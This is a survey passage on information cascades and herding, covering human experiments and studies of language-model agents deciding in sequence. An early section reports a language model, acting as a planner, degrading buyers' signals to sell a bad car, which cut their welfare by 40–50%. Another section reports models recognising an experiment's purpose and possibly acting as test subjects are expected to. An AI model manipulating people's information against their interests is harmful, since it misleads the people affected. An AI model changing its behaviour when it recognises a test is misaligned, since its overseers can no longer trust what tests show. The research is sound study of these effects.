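The same control can make agents worse off. A planner that wants everyone to buy a product, whether or not it is good, may pay for accurate signals when opinion is against the product, because a signal that contradicts that opinion is its best chance of a sale. When opinion moderately favours the product, the planner may pay to make signals less accurate. If agents are 69% sure the product is good and their signals are normally right 70% of the time, lowering that accuracy to just below 69% makes them ignore their signals and buy.

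Arghal and colleagues then used the language model EXAONE Deep 32B as both the planner and a series of car buyers. For most levels of public belief, the accuracy the planner chose was within 10% of the calculated optimum. When the car was bad and the planner wanted to sell it, buyers' welfare was 40% to 50% lower than with no intervention, in both the calculations and the language-model simulations.

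The buyers deviated from the theory by reacting too strongly to messages that contradicted their beliefs and too weakly to messages that agreed with them, so it took stronger public agreement to start a cascade. The language model's own policy worked better on them than the policy calculated for rational agents. The planner's prompt stated its goal and its costs, so the experiment shows that the model could steer a herd when asked, but not that it would do so unprompted.

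## Experiments with human subjects

In the models in the preceding sections, agents weigh evidence correctly or err in ways the modeller has chosen. Experiments show how people weigh evidence when they can see what others have done. In most of them, the researchers know the right answer and the quality of every signal, so they can tell when a participant should have followed the others but did not.

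### Urns and free signals

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) reports the first laboratory test of cascades. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held the reverse. Six participants took turns to draw a ball in private from the same urn, put it back and guess which urn it was. A draw pointed to the right urn two thirds of the time, and a correct guess earned cash. Each participant knew the earlier guesses but not the earlier draws. In the main version, a cascade formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible.

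That fits the theory well, but a participant who merely counted guesses would have behaved much like one who applied Bayes' rule. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, designed an experiment to separate the two and found little support for rational updating. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data better. This rule can fit the data even where cascades occur, because a person's own signal usually agrees with the majority, and only cases where the two conflict show which one the person follows.

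Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, collected conflicts between participants' private signals and other people's choices from 13 experiments, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants. A rational participant abandons a private signal as soon as it is more likely wrong than right. The average participant did so only when the odds against the signal exceeded 2 to 1. When participants would have done better to follow others, they followed them only 44% of the time. In *The Wisdom Of Others*, the economist Hanson suggests that one reason people avoid copying is that it makes them look unsure of their own information and judgment.

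Part of this stubbornness came from the way Weizsäcker measured it. He estimated the value of contradicting a signal from how often doing so had been correct in the data, and that depends on luck. If one urn happens to come up too often in a small experiment, guessing that urn looks like a better choice than it was. In four sets of experimental conditions, the method implied that even the first person in line, who had nobody to follow, should have contradicted their own signal. Participants knew the true odds but could not have known which urn would come up too often.

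Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, showed how much this matters by applying the method to simulated players who judged the odds correctly and made only small random errors. These players made the better choice 88% of the time when following others was best, but Weizsäcker's method put the figure at 61%. Ziegelmeyer and his co-authors then recalculated the human results using the true odds and a slightly different set of 30,683 decisions:

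| When following others was best | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who followed others | 44% | 60% |
| Odds against own signal at which half abandoned it | about 2.1 to 1 | about 1.6 to 1 |

So the bias remains, but it is smaller and costs participants less. They earned 87% of what the best choice would have paid when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have followed their own signal. The same three researchers also ran a single large experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the bias nearly disappeared.

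Not every group favours its own evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite experiments in which some financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' incorrect choices instead of their own signals.

### How stubbornness can protect a group

A person who sticks with a private signal for too long makes a worse guess but gives later people better evidence. Suppose signals are right 60% of the time and one option has been chosen two more times than the other. For someone whose own signal favors the less popular option, the odds are 1.5 to 1 that the signal is wrong. A rational person copies the majority, and a cascade begins. A person who copies only at odds of at least 1.6 to 1, or 2 to 1, follows their own signal, so their choice still reveals it. If everyone behaves this way and knows that the others do, a cascade begins only when one option leads by three.

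On average, about eight people then choose before the cascade starts, instead of about four, and the cascade is right 77% of the time instead of 69%. People who hold out against a lead of two are right only 40% of the time, whereas they would be right 60% of the time if they copied. But each line has fewer than one such person on average, and everyone who chooses after the cascade starts is eight percentage points more likely to be right. People who hold out supply some of the information that a self-interested rational person would withhold, and some may do so deliberately to help those behind them.

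The benefit depends on how accurate the signals are. If they are right 70% of the time and tied agents follow their own signals, an option with a lead of two is still favored 7 to 3 after an agent counts a contrary signal. Those odds are enough to persuade the average participant on either estimate, so the bias changes nothing. At the other extreme, a group whose members never copy is no more accurate than one person alone.

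People also sometimes go against a cascade when the standard model predicts they will follow it. In Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues' *Fragility of information cascades*, participants who had seen five or more identical guesses went against them 15% of the time. Participants' stated beliefs also grew stronger as the run of guesses lengthened. In the standard model this growing confidence is a mistake, because every guess after the cascade begins is an imitation and adds no new information.

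It is less of a mistake if other people are stubborn too. Suppose signals are right 70% of the time, and half of the people whose signal contradicts the run follow their signal anyway. Each new person then has a 15% chance of breaking a correct run and a 35% chance of breaking a wrong one. Each person who continues the run therefore multiplies the odds that it is correct by about 1.3, and five in a row multiply them by almost four. Stubborn people expose a wrong cascade in the same way as the "revealers" described earlier, although nobody has appointed them to do so.

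*Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey, Rogers and McKelvey, 2007) reports longer experiments in which cascades repeatedly collapsed and formed again. When a cascade reversed, it moved from the wrong answer to the right one more often than from right to wrong.

### Counting the first people too often

Stubbornness offers little protection when people misread where the crowd's opinion came from. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) tested this with a task that needs only addition. Each participant received a number and tried to report the sum of that number and the numbers of everyone who had moved earlier. When participants moved one at a time, they only had to add their own number to the latest report.

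In another version, four people moved at once. Let *S*₁ be the sum of the first four people's numbers and *S*₂ the sum of the next four's. Each member of the second group should report *S*₁ plus their own number, so their four reports add up to 4*S*₁ + *S*₂. Each member of the third group needs *S*₁ + *S*₂, so they must subtract 3*S*₁ from the second group's total and then add their own number. Someone who just adds all eight earlier reports counts the first group's numbers five times.

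Participants rarely subtracted the repeated information. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Through Imitation* that participants would have done much better on average by ignoring their predecessors altogether. This failure to account for repetition is the correlation neglect that Eyster and Rabin had modelled, and it appeared mainly when the task's structure made the repetition hard to undo.

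### When redundant choices help

Agranov and colleagues found that people did better when they saw other people's choices, although everyone could already see all the evidence. Those choices contained nothing new, so a rational person should have ignored them, and a person prone to correlation neglect should have done worse for having seen them.

Participants played in groups of eight. An urn held six balls of one colour and four of the other, and in each of 20 rounds everyone guessed the majority colour and then saw a fresh draw. One randomly chosen guess determined the payment, which was $20 if the guess was right and $5 if it was wrong. In one version, participants saw every ball drawn by anyone in the group. In another, they also saw everyone's past guesses. A screen kept a record of all this information, so participants didn't need to remember it.

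Participants who also saw others' guesses were correct about 5 percentage points more often, and agreed with one another about 10 points more often. Most of the improvement in accuracy came when the evidence was close. When the two colours were within 14 balls of each other, participants chose the leading colour 79% of the time if they could see others' guesses and 73% if they could not. When one colour was far ahead, they paid little attention to the guesses.

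This is probably because people make mistakes in reading even a complete record, and different people make different mistakes. If each person picks the leading colour 73% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of seven others picks it 91% of the time. Copying the majority then corrects errors of reasoning, which the cascade models leave out because they assume agents reason perfectly.

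Agranov and colleagues describe this with a formula in which the probability of guessing red is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*βS* + *γA*))).

*S* is red's lead over green divided by *n*^*ψ*, where *n* is the number of balls drawn. *A* is 1 if a randomly chosen member of the group guessed red in the last round and −1 if that member guessed green. When participants could see everything, *β* was about 1.27, *γ* about 0.65 and *ψ* about 0.63. Suppose a hundred balls have been drawn and red leads by 10. A participant who notices a red guess then picks red 79% of the time, and one who notices a green guess picks red 51% of the time. With a lead of 30, the figures are 94% and 81%.

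The 5-point gain is not firmly established, since it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. All three sessions of the version without guesses were online, while half the sessions of the other version were in a laboratory. The laboratory results closely matched the online ones, however. In a similar experiment with pairs, where there is no majority to average out errors, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2020) found no significant effect of seeing the other person's guesses.

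In other versions of the experiment by Agranov and colleagues, each person saw only their own draws. Letting them also see others' guesses raised the share of correct guesses by about 8 points, and letting them see others' draws instead raised it by about 8 more. Enlarging the group from four to eight added 6.5 points when all draws and guesses were public, but made no detectable difference when only guesses were. Adding people improves a group's accuracy much more reliably if they share their evidence as well as their conclusions.

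### Paying for evidence

In theory, when signals have a price, only the first person in line should buy one. *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory* (Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2004) tested this by letting each participant decide whether to buy a signal for a small price. Participants bought too many, as Kraemer, Nöth and Weber had also reported in 2000. Purchases fell as a run of identical choices grew longer, so participants still relied on others to some extent.

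Kübler and Weizsäcker's explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead, with less confidence at each step. To copy the first person confidently, the second has to trust that the first bought a signal and used it properly. The third has to work out that the second person's choice adds no information, and so on for each later person.

A little distrust of the first person is enough to justify buying a signal. If signals are right 70% of the time but the second person thinks the first is right only 65% of the time, buying a signal raises the second person's expected accuracy by 5 percentage points. They should buy one if it costs less than that gain is worth to them.

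Such purchases can help others, just as stubbornness does. If the second and third people also buy signals and follow them, everyone from the fourth on can copy the majority and be right 78% of the time instead of 70%. This requires only two extra signals, however long the line is. If everyone keeps buying, though, the later purchases cost more than they add.

People who buy too many signals could doubt others' judgment or just prefer their own evidence. In *Information choice in a social learning experiment*, Duffy, Hopkins, Kornienko and Ma (2019) had participants choose between a private signal and a view of earlier choices before guessing. In a later experiment, *Lone wolf or herd animal?*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko also varied how often the right answer changed. Earlier choices are a good guide only when the answer seldom changes, so a person who prefers the same source in both conditions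 has a bias. This separates a "lone wolf", who avoids social information even when it is better, from someone who avoids it for good reason.

The direction of the error may also depend on what people can buy, since they leaned towards conformity in the experiment described earlier that charged them to see others' choices.

### Searchers and copiers in a changing task

Rogers' paradox concerns a changing world, where old answers can become wrong. Kameda and Nakanishi studied it in laboratory experiments in two papers, published in 2002 and 2003. Participants had to guess which of two nests a rabbit was in. The rabbit usually stayed in the same nest between rounds but sometimes moved. Players could pay for a search, which gave imperfect evidence of the rabbit's current position, or rely on what some other group members had chosen in the previous round, which they could see for free.

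Some people searched and others copied, as the models predict, and fewer searched when searching cost more. The second paper compared groups that could copy with groups that could not. The groups that could copy earned more on average, whereas Rogers' model implies that both kinds of group would earn the same.

How people copied probably explains the difference. Unlike Rogers' copiers, people can search when they are unsure and copy otherwise. This makes them more like Enquist and colleagues' critical learners, who escape the paradox.

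The mix alone does not strongly support the theory, because a group would also contain both types if some people just enjoyed searching or disliked taking risks. The response to cost is stronger evidence, because it shows that people adjusted their searching to what it was worth.

### Songs in parallel worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied popularity, which has no right answer, unlike the questions about urns and rabbits. In an online market called the Music Lab, more than 14,000 visitors could listen to any of 48 unfamiliar songs and download those they liked. The researchers assigned each visitor to one of several separate "worlds". In one, visitors saw no information about others' choices, so its downloads measured each song's independent appeal. In eight others, visitors saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

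Running the same music market eight times, in separate "worlds", shows how much a song's success depends on chance. Songs' success was more unequal and harder to predict when visitors could see download counts. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th in the world where visitors could not see the counts, but first in one of the other worlds and 40th in another. The first experiment showed the songs in a random grid. The second listed them in order of popularity, which made success even more unequal and even harder to predict.

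Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, reanalysed the data as a benchmark for language models. They tested whether a song's share of downloads among the first 30 visitors to a world or its share in the independent world better predicted its later popularity. The early share predicted better when the songs appeared in order of popularity, and the independent share predicted better when they appeared in a random grid.

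The effect of early luck also faded over time. Van de Rijt's 2022 reanalysis, whose method Hashemi and colleagues describe, compared the earlier and later halves of the choices in each world with the independent ranking. The later choices matched it more closely. Salganik and Watts (2008) tested this more severely by showing visitors false counts that made the least popular songs look like the most popular. The most appealing songs eventually recovered.

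An early lead in downloads does not disappear from the total as soon as new visitors start choosing more accurately. If a song gets 30% of the first thousand downloads because of early luck and 10% of the next thousand, it still has 20% of the total. Anyone who looks only at the total will overestimate the song's appeal long after visitors have stopped doing so.

The self-correction probably owes much to the site's design, which made visitors listen to a song before they could download it. The counts steered visitors towards certain songs, and on average they tried only about four of the 48, so a good song with a low count could go unheard for a while. But visitors still judged each song they tried by ear, so almost every download followed a check of a kind. A person who copies a guess about an urn skips that check, as does an agent that cites a database entry without rerunning the analysis.

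## Language models that see others' choices at no cost

People in the urn experiments tended to favour their own draws, while visitors to the Music Lab tended to favour songs that others had downloaded. Language models show a similar split. They often follow a private signal when told how accurate it is, even when they would do better to copy others. When models judge songs themselves and can see a running count of others' recommendations, they mostly follow the count more than people do. In both kinds of experiment, the agents get their own evidence and see others' choices without giving anything up.

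### Traders with a 70% signal

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders act one at a time. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades and the current price, and can buy, sell or do nothing. Traders say in advance what they would do on a good signal and on a bad one, which shows directly whether the signal affects their decision. After each trade, a computer adjusts the price.

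Whether copying is profitable depends on how far the price moves after each trade. In one version, the price fully reflects what earlier trades reveal, so traders should always follow their own signals. In another, the computer sets the price assuming a high chance that earlier traders knew nothing. The price then moves too slowly, and a trader can profit by joining a run of purchases. In a third version, the price stays at 50, as in the standard cascade model, and copying is profitable once one side leads by two trades.

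Hansen and Lee tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, and averaged the results. The professionals played only the first two versions:

| Version | Followed own signal: people | Followed own signal: models | Same trade on either signal: people | Same trade on either signal: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price reflects earlier trades | 46% | 61% | 19% | 9% |
| Price moves too slowly | 51% | 97% | 12% | 0% |

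In most of the other decisions, the models traded on one signal and did nothing on the other, or did nothing on either. When the price was fixed, they followed their own signals more than 99% of the time.

Hansen and Lee call a decision "rational" if it follows the private signal, but following the signal was often a mistake. In the two versions where copying could help, it would have been the better choice in about a third of the models' decisions, but the models almost never copied. The professionals also missed most of their chances to benefit from copying.

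The models' written explanations suggest why. In one round with a slow-moving price, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that the asset was worth 70 on average after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would buy in the first case and sell in the second. It ignored the earlier trades. With those included, the asset was worth 96 on average after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so Claude 3.7 should have bought either way.

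When the price did reflect earlier trades, the same omission led some models to trade against the crowd. After a run of sales had pushed the price down to 15.52, two agents said they would buy even on a bad signal because they valued the asset at 30, although its expected value on a bad signal was about 7. In this version, whenever a model made the same trade on either signal, it was trading against the crowd. So these models avoided herding largely because they did not learn from one another.

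Telling the models to use all available information to maximise their payoff changed little. Hansen and Lee then added a prompt that stated when copying was the best choice. With a slow-moving price, the models copied in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. They still missed many profitable chances to copy. The models could therefore follow advice to copy, but did not derive it from a general instruction to seek profit.

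The models behind these averages also differed widely, as Hansen and Lee (2026) report in a later version of the paper. When the price reflected earlier trades, Llama 3 followed its signal 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 only 37%. In the slow-price version, the models followed their signals almost every time when green meant good news and red meant bad, but only 51% of the time when the researchers reversed the colours. With the colours reversed, Claude 3.5 traded the wrong way every time, while Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, behaved much as before.

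### Advisors with a stated accuracy

Hansen and Lee's traders had to infer what earlier trades revealed. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) removes the need for that inference by stating how accurate the other opinions are. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, chose between two diagnoses, two legal outcomes or two types of investment. Each had one piece of private evidence and the opinions of one to three advisors. Within each task, the evidence and every advisor had the same stated accuracy.

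The researchers estimated a weight for each source, which measures how far the source moved the models' answers relative to the shift that Bayes' rule prescribes for its stated accuracy. A weight of 1 means the answers moved by the right amount, and a smaller weight means they moved too little.

| Task | Stated accuracy | Weight on own evidence | Weight on each advisor | Followed own evidence when the two sides balanced |
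|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |
| Medical | 67% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |

The models gave advisors too much weight only in the legal task, where every source was barely more accurate than chance. The models weighted human and AI advisors almost equally. The researchers conclude that uncertainty makes models shift from weighing evidence towards something like social conformity.

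A simpler possibility is that the models count the advisors who agree and pay too little attention to how reliable they are. When a model's own evidence points one way and two advisors point the other, the estimated weights imply that the model will put the probability that the advisors are right at about 62% in the investment task, 63% in the medical task and 61% in the legal task. The correct figures are 70%, 67% and 55%. The design cannot confirm this explanation, because each level of accuracy appears in only one task, so the legal setting itself may also have affected the answers.

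The researchers made up the advisors' opinions, so no cascade could form. But the results suggest roughly what would happen if such models chose in turn, assuming they settled ties at the rates in the table and always joined an option that led by two. In the investment task, their cascades would be right about 77% of the time, compared with 84% if tied agents always followed their own evidence. In the legal task, their cascades would be right 56% of the time, barely more often than a single piece of evidence.

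### Sharing decisions and sharing beliefs

*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2024) proves that agents deciding one after another will form a cascade if each combines a language model with a separate program that applies Bayes' rule. The language model reads a text, such as a product review, and reduces it to a simple observation. The program combines this observation with earlier agents' decisions and chooses an action. The cascade begins after a finite number of agents, even if the agents also share a limited number of their private observations.

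The theorem extends the 1992 cascade models to a new kind of agent. It applies to systems built this way, where the program makes the inferences that Hansen and Lee's traders failed to make. Language models that reason unaided may not form a cascade, though not necessarily because they learn more.

Jain and Krishnamurthy also study how to delay herding when agents would prefer to keep their observations private. Under certain conditions, the best policy has a threshold, where agents reveal their observations on one side and are free to herd on the other. Banerjee's proposal to isolate the first agents has a similar purpose.

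Agents can also share probabilities instead of decisions. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues connected 12 agents running on GPT-OSS-120B in one network and 23 in another. The agents had to identify which of three films a set of tags described. In each of 15 rounds, an agent received a new tag, updated its probabilities and then revised them after seeing its neighbours' probabilities. Both networks settled on the right film, even though the larger one received some vague or misleading tags.

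The agents' beliefs stayed close to the predictions of a rule in which neighbours average their beliefs instead of adding them up. If an agent and its neighbour both think one of two films is 80% likely, averaging leaves them at 80%. If they treated the two beliefs as independent evidence, they would reach 94%. Averaging therefore limits the double counting that misled Eyster and Rabin's naive agents, and the new tags keep adding evidence. But the right answer was *Pulp Fiction* in every run, so the experiment cannot show how often such networks would settle on a wrong answer.

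### The Music Lab with language models

Hashemi and colleagues had language models form their own opinions of 48 songs, whereas the researchers in the experiments above supplied each agent's evidence in a simple form. They let the models' influence on one another build up, following the design of the Music Lab experiment with humans. They tested 13 models in separate populations, with 168,480 agents in all. The songs were new, so no model could have learned during training how popular they were. Agents saw titles and lyrics but heard no music.

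Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It picked four songs from the list of titles, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Every model had 17 separate worlds:

- In one independent world of 1,440 agents, nobody saw what others had recommended.
- In eight worlds of 720 agents with weak influence, agents saw how many recommendations each song had, with the titles in random order.
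- In eight worlds of 720 agents with strong influence, agents saw the same counts, with the most recommended songs at the top.

Every world started with all counts at zero, so all the influence came from the agents' own recommendations.

The main measure compares each song's share of recommendations under influence, *p*, with its share in the independent world, *q*. Added up over all the songs, the divergence is

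Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

which is zero if influence changes nothing. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as far as GPT-5.

A population can have a high divergence just from exaggerating its favourites, without promoting the wrong songs. Suppose two songs have independent shares of 60% and 40%. If influence changes these to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.23. If influence instead swaps the two shares, so the less appealing song leads, the divergence is only 0.08.

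The table shows how closely songs' popularity tracked their appeal and agents' early choices, using correlations where 1 is a perfect match. The appeal columns compare songs' shares under influence with their shares in the independent world. The early-choice columns compare shares among the first 30 agents with shares among all later agents.

| Population | Appeal, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | Early choices, weak influence | Early choices, strong influence |
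|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Reasoning models work through a problem before answering. Among them, songs' popularity tracked their appeal about as closely as it did among people under weak influence, and more closely under strong influence, so much of their divergence may have come from exaggerating the popularity of songs they already liked. Appeal mattered much less in many of the other populations. With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the later ones almost perfectly.

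Hashemi and colleagues also measured how much a song's share varied between worlds that had started out the same. Under weak influence, all 13 models produced less predictable outcomes than people did. Under strong influence, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced slightly more predictable outcomes than people did, and the other ten produced less predictable ones.

More capable models herded less. Models without reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Models that scored higher on a general index of ability also diverged less. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weaker correlation just missed statistical significance. Reasoning models tended to score higher, and the models also differed in size and training,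 so the cause of the difference is unclear.

Language models were also less likely to recover from early mistakes. Hashemi and colleagues applied van de Rijt's test to both people and models. In the human data, later choices matched the independent ranking better than earlier ones in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the models, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The better models may have had less to correct, but populations that herded less still did not reliably correct themselves. They might have done so in longer runs.

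As in the human version, the counts could steer agents towards popular songs before they examined any. When Hashemi and colleagues let each agent read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, divergence and unpredictability fell, though the main patterns remained.

The comparison with people is rough, because human visitors heard the songs, chose how many to try and downloaded them instead of recommending them. People also favoured songs near the top of a list, even when the order was random, whereas most of the models did not. Some of the apparent human herding under strong influence may therefore have come from a habit of starting at the top, so Hashemi and colleagues suspect the comparison understates how much more the models respond to popularity than people do. They say a matched experiment with people is needed to rule out effects of the differences in design.

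Each population also consisted of copies of one model, and its agents could not talk to one another. There was no right answer and no reward for accuracy. The experiment therefore measures how far influence shifts a model's recommendations from those it would make alone, but not whether they get worse.

### Two of ten contacts, or twenty of a hundred

Agents in a network usually see only their own contacts' choices, and some have many more contacts than others. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. The agents decided whether to share one of four political posts, such as "Migration must be stopped." The prompt gave the number of accounts an agent followed and the number of those that supported the post.

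The agents responded to both the number and the proportion of their contacts who had shared a post. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had, although the proportion was the same. The number of sharers needed to make sharing more likely than not rose with the number of contacts. It was about 6 or 7 among 20 contacts, 9 to 15 among 50, and 12 to 18 among 152.

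If sharing a post were evidence that its claim is true, it would be reasonable to respond to the number of contacts who shared it. Twenty endorsements would be stronger evidence than two, and contacts who did not share the post may never have seen it, so their silence would be only weak evidence against the claim. But these posts state opinions, and the prompt told agents to maximise engagement, so the experiment does not show whether the model was weighing evidence.

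An agent that declines to share decides again whenever another contact shares. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the probability that it shares when *j* of its *k* contacts have done so. By the time *m* contacts have shared, the probability that the agent has shared too is

1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) × (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) × … × (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)).

For example, five decisions with a 10% chance of sharing each give a 41% chance of sharing at least once. Baumann and Starnini measured *f* by querying single agents about two million times for each post, and used the results in an existing theory of cascades. The theory's predictions closely matched most of the full simulations.

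The predictions failed when the researchers replaced these measurements with a single average response that depended only on the proportion of contacts who had shared. In networks with a few very well-connected agents, the average response predicted that almost any number of initial sharers would set off a large cascade. In the full simulations, however, between 6% and 15% of agents had to share a post at the start before it reached half the network. The average gave equal weight to each number of contacts, so the 11% of agents with ten or more contacts made up 94% of it. Well-connected agents share a post when a smaller proportion of their contacts have shared it.

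The average response can also underestimate how far a post spreads. In a sparse network, a post supporting gun rights spread from about 1.6% of agents to 73%, a cascade that the average response did not predict. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared this post, the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with 45% under the average response.

We may therefore learn little about a network in which agents have different numbers of contacts by testing one agent in a group of fixed size. Baumann and Starnini tested only one model, one prompt and four posts, and their agents had no memory, so other systems would have to be measured separately.

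### Whether a summary of votes creates the herding

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) argues that the results of many simulations with language models come from how researchers set them up. It reviews 576 studies and finds that six recent models could identify an experiment's purpose from its instructions in 65% of cases. A model that recognises a conformity test may imitate the behaviour it associates with subjects in such tests.

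The researchers repeated an experiment by Cho and colleagues in which a model could change its answer to a multiple-choice question after reading a summary of how many other agents had picked each option. In the new version, the model joined a round-table discussion and had to work out the others' opinions from what they said. Herding fell, and in some configurations it disappeared. Overall, the odds that a model would change its answer were 1.54 times as high with the summary as with the discussion. At that ratio, a model that changed its answer 30% of the time after a discussion would change it about 40% of the time after a summary.

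The new version changed both how the model learned of others' opinions and how easily it could recognise the experiment, so it is unclear which change mattered. *The PIMMUR Principles* tested such changes one at a time in a separate experiment about friends and enemies. Letting agents interact made almost no difference to the results, but making the experiment's purpose harder to recognise made a large difference.

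The objection to summaries applies most directly to *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, where the models read opinions that the researchers had made up. It applies less to Hansen and Lee, whose traders saw other agents' trades, or to Hashemi and colleagues, whose agents produced the counts. In both studies, agents responded to an environment shaped by other agents, which *The PIMMUR Principles* accepts. Baumann and Starnini made up the counts when they tested single agents, but in their full simulations the agents produced them.

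Models' recognition of the experiments could affect all these studies, since most of them adapt well-known ones. But it doesn't easily explain Hansen and Lee's results, because a model that recognised a classic herding experiment and acted as expected should have herded.

*The PIMMUR Principles* mainly concerns claims about human behaviour. People seldom receive an exact tally of their friends' opinions, but an AI agent that searches a ranked database or a shopping site may well see an exact count of others' choices, so including one in its prompt is realistic. The objection therefore weakens comparisons with people more than it weakens findings about agents that read such counts.

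### Why the results differ

The four main experiments gave agents very different information:

| Study | Agent's own evidence | What it saw of others | Right answer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | Signal with stated accuracy | Up to seven trades and a price | Yes | Mostly followed own signal |
| *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* | Evidence with stated accuracy | One to three opinions with stated accuracy | Yes | Used both, with too much weight on weak advisors |
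| Hashemi and colleagues | Lyrics of four songs | Counts from up to 719 earlier agents | No | Mostly followed others more than people did |
| Baumann and Starnini | The post itself | Number of contacts who had shared | No | Response varied with number and proportion |

Models may lean towards whichever source comes with a number, since a number gives them something to calculate with. Hansen and Lee's traders turned a 70% signal into an expected value of 70 and often did no further calculation, as the earlier trades had no stated accuracy. When advisors' opinions also had a stated accuracy, models used them. Song lyrics have no stated accuracy, and the most noticeable number beside a song's title is its count of recommendations. This explanation would fit the results, but none of these experiments tests it directly.

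The aim of the task also matters. Agents in the song experiment were choosing what to recommend to others, and earlier recommendations are some evidence of what others like, so following them is not clearly a mistake. A trader, by contrast, gains nothing by buying a popular asset if the price already reflects its popularity. But this cannot fully explain why the traders ignored one another, because they also did so when the price was fixed and copying would have been profitable.

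Both experiments had feedback, because the traders and the song recommenders responded to choices that earlier agents in the same population had made. The feedback could build up much further in a world of 720 agents than in a market that closed after eight trades. Suppose 60% of agents would choose song A if left alone and the rest would choose song B, but a share *w* of all agents instead pick whichever song is ahead. If B takes an early lead, A gets only 0.6 × (1 − *w*) of new choices. This is less than half when *w* is greater than one sixth, so B tends to stay ahead. If *w* is smaller, A tends to catch up. A modest difference in how individual agents respond can therefore determine whether a population corrects itself.

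Differences between generations of models do not explain the split. Hansen and Lee's models were older than the best ones in the song experiment, yet they hardly herded. The advisor and song experiments both tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the type of task must account for some of the difference. Within the song experiment, the more capable models herded less, and Hashemi and colleagues expect susceptibility on simple tasks like this to decline as models improve. They warn that it could rise again on harder tasks, or when agents can persuade or reward one another. Running the same models through both designs and changing one feature at a time would show how much each explanation contributes.

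## Whom language models trust and when they pay to verify

In the experiments above, language models got their own evidence for free. When they have to pay for it, how much they buy shows how much they trust the source they could rely on instead. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) therefore measures trust by counting how often a model pays to check its teammates' work.

### A coin to check a teammate

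In Chen's game, four agents are in an escape room that opens with a four-part password. Each agent solves one arithmetic puzzle to get one part. For the other parts, it sees only the names of the agents that have endorsed an answer, not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, verify or volunteer. To verify, it spends one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it. If it gets the same answer, its name is added to the public list of endorsers. If not, its own answer becomes a rival option. To volunteer, it submits a password made from the answers on offer.

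A correct password frees every survivor, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape score the coins they have left, and the others score nothing.

Three of the agents run on the same model. The fourth, D, is a script that gives right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule. The agents play a series of games and carry a running summary from one to the next, so they can learn how reliable D is. They must infer D's mistakes from rival answers or from a volunteer's death.

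Some models are more cautious than others, so Chen compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasoned normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game. These counts must cover all three model agents, since one agent's four coins could not pay for six checks.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in first game only | Score when D always right |
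|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.08 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.79 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 0.86 |

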